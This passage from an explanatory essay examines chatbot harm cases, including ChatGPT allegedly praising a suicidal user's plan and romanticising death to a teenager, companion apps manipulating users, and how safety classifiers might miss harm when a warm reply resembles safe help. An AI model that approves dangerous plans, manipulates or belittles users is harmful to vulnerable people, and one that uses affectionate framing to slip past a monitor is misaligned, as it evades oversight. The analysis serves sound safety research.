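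Public accounts don't establish whether a separate classifier was checking the conversation. The eventual mention of a crisis line suggests that something in the system had responded to the danger, but this could have been the language model itself. According to these accounts, Shamblin was open about his intentions, so a classifier that received his messages would not have needed to interpret ChatGPT's tone to recognise that he was at risk. If a classifier did recognise the risk, the important question is why the conversation continued.

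A chatbot's tone becomes relevant to safety once the user is known to be in danger. Praising someone's courage and calm is harmless before an exam but could be deadly if the person is in crisis. Warmth could even lower a monitor's estimate of harm. The monitor in *AERIC*, for example, lowers its harm score for replies that resemble safe help, and affectionate approval of a dangerous plan might resemble it too. A useful test would compare supportive replies that direct a distressed person towards help with equally supportive replies that endorse a dangerous plan.

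In October 2026 Tech Justice Law (2026) announced a lawsuit over the death of a 15-year-old in Lebanon that April. According to Focal News, the suit alleges that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor and romanticised death when it discussed ancient thinkers. It also alleges that the boy had told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts. The same remarks about death might have been unobjectionable in an essay on Stoicism. If the allegations are accurate, the remarks were dangerous because of the boy's state of mind, which a classifier could have detected only from his earlier messages.

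### What case reports can and cannot establish

One authentic transcript is enough to prove that a chatbot has written a certain kind of reply. This is useful because it refutes anyone who thinks the problem exists only in test sets. But a transcript, or even thousands of them, can't establish how common such replies are. The number of complaints depends on three things:

complaints = replies × share that are harmful × share of harmful replies that users report

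A chatbot that writes ten million replies a day could receive 100 complaints because one reply in 100,000 is harmful and users report every one, or because one in 1,000 is harmful and users report one in a hundred. In the second case, the chatbot would write a hundred times as many harmful replies.

The reporting rate probably also varies with the kind of harm. In the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, people's inclination to warn others about the app averaged 62 after the pleading message, 36 after the hint and 35 after the neutral farewell. If this holds outside the laboratory, complaints will overrepresent crude manipulation relative to subtle manipulation. Strangers could see and share Grok's public replies within minutes, but the recipient of a veiled insult in a private chat may be its only reader and may not be sure that it was an insult.

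Companies can measure how often something happens in chatbot conversations because they hold the records. In October 2025, as PolitiFact notes, OpenAI reported that around 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations containing explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That figure covers what users write, and no developer appears to have published a comparable one for chatbot replies that belittle users, pressure them or approve of a dangerous plan. To produce one, people would have to read a random sample of replies in context, with safeguards for users' privacy.

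A case report also can't show that a classifier failed unless it includes what happened inside the company's software. An investigator would need to know whether a classifier checked the reply, which parts of the conversation it received, what score it gave, what the threshold was, and what the software did after a flag. None of these details is public for Robert, Grok, the companion apps or ChatGPT in the Shamblin case. Without them, nobody can tell whether a classifier missed the harm in a warm reply or flagged it correctly and the software took no action.

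The lawsuits may eventually supply some of this information, because each side in an American civil case can demand relevant records from the other. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) counted eight new complaints from state attorneys general and five from private plaintiffs in one week of October 2026. But outsiders may never see the logs, since companies often ask courts to keep technical records confidential.
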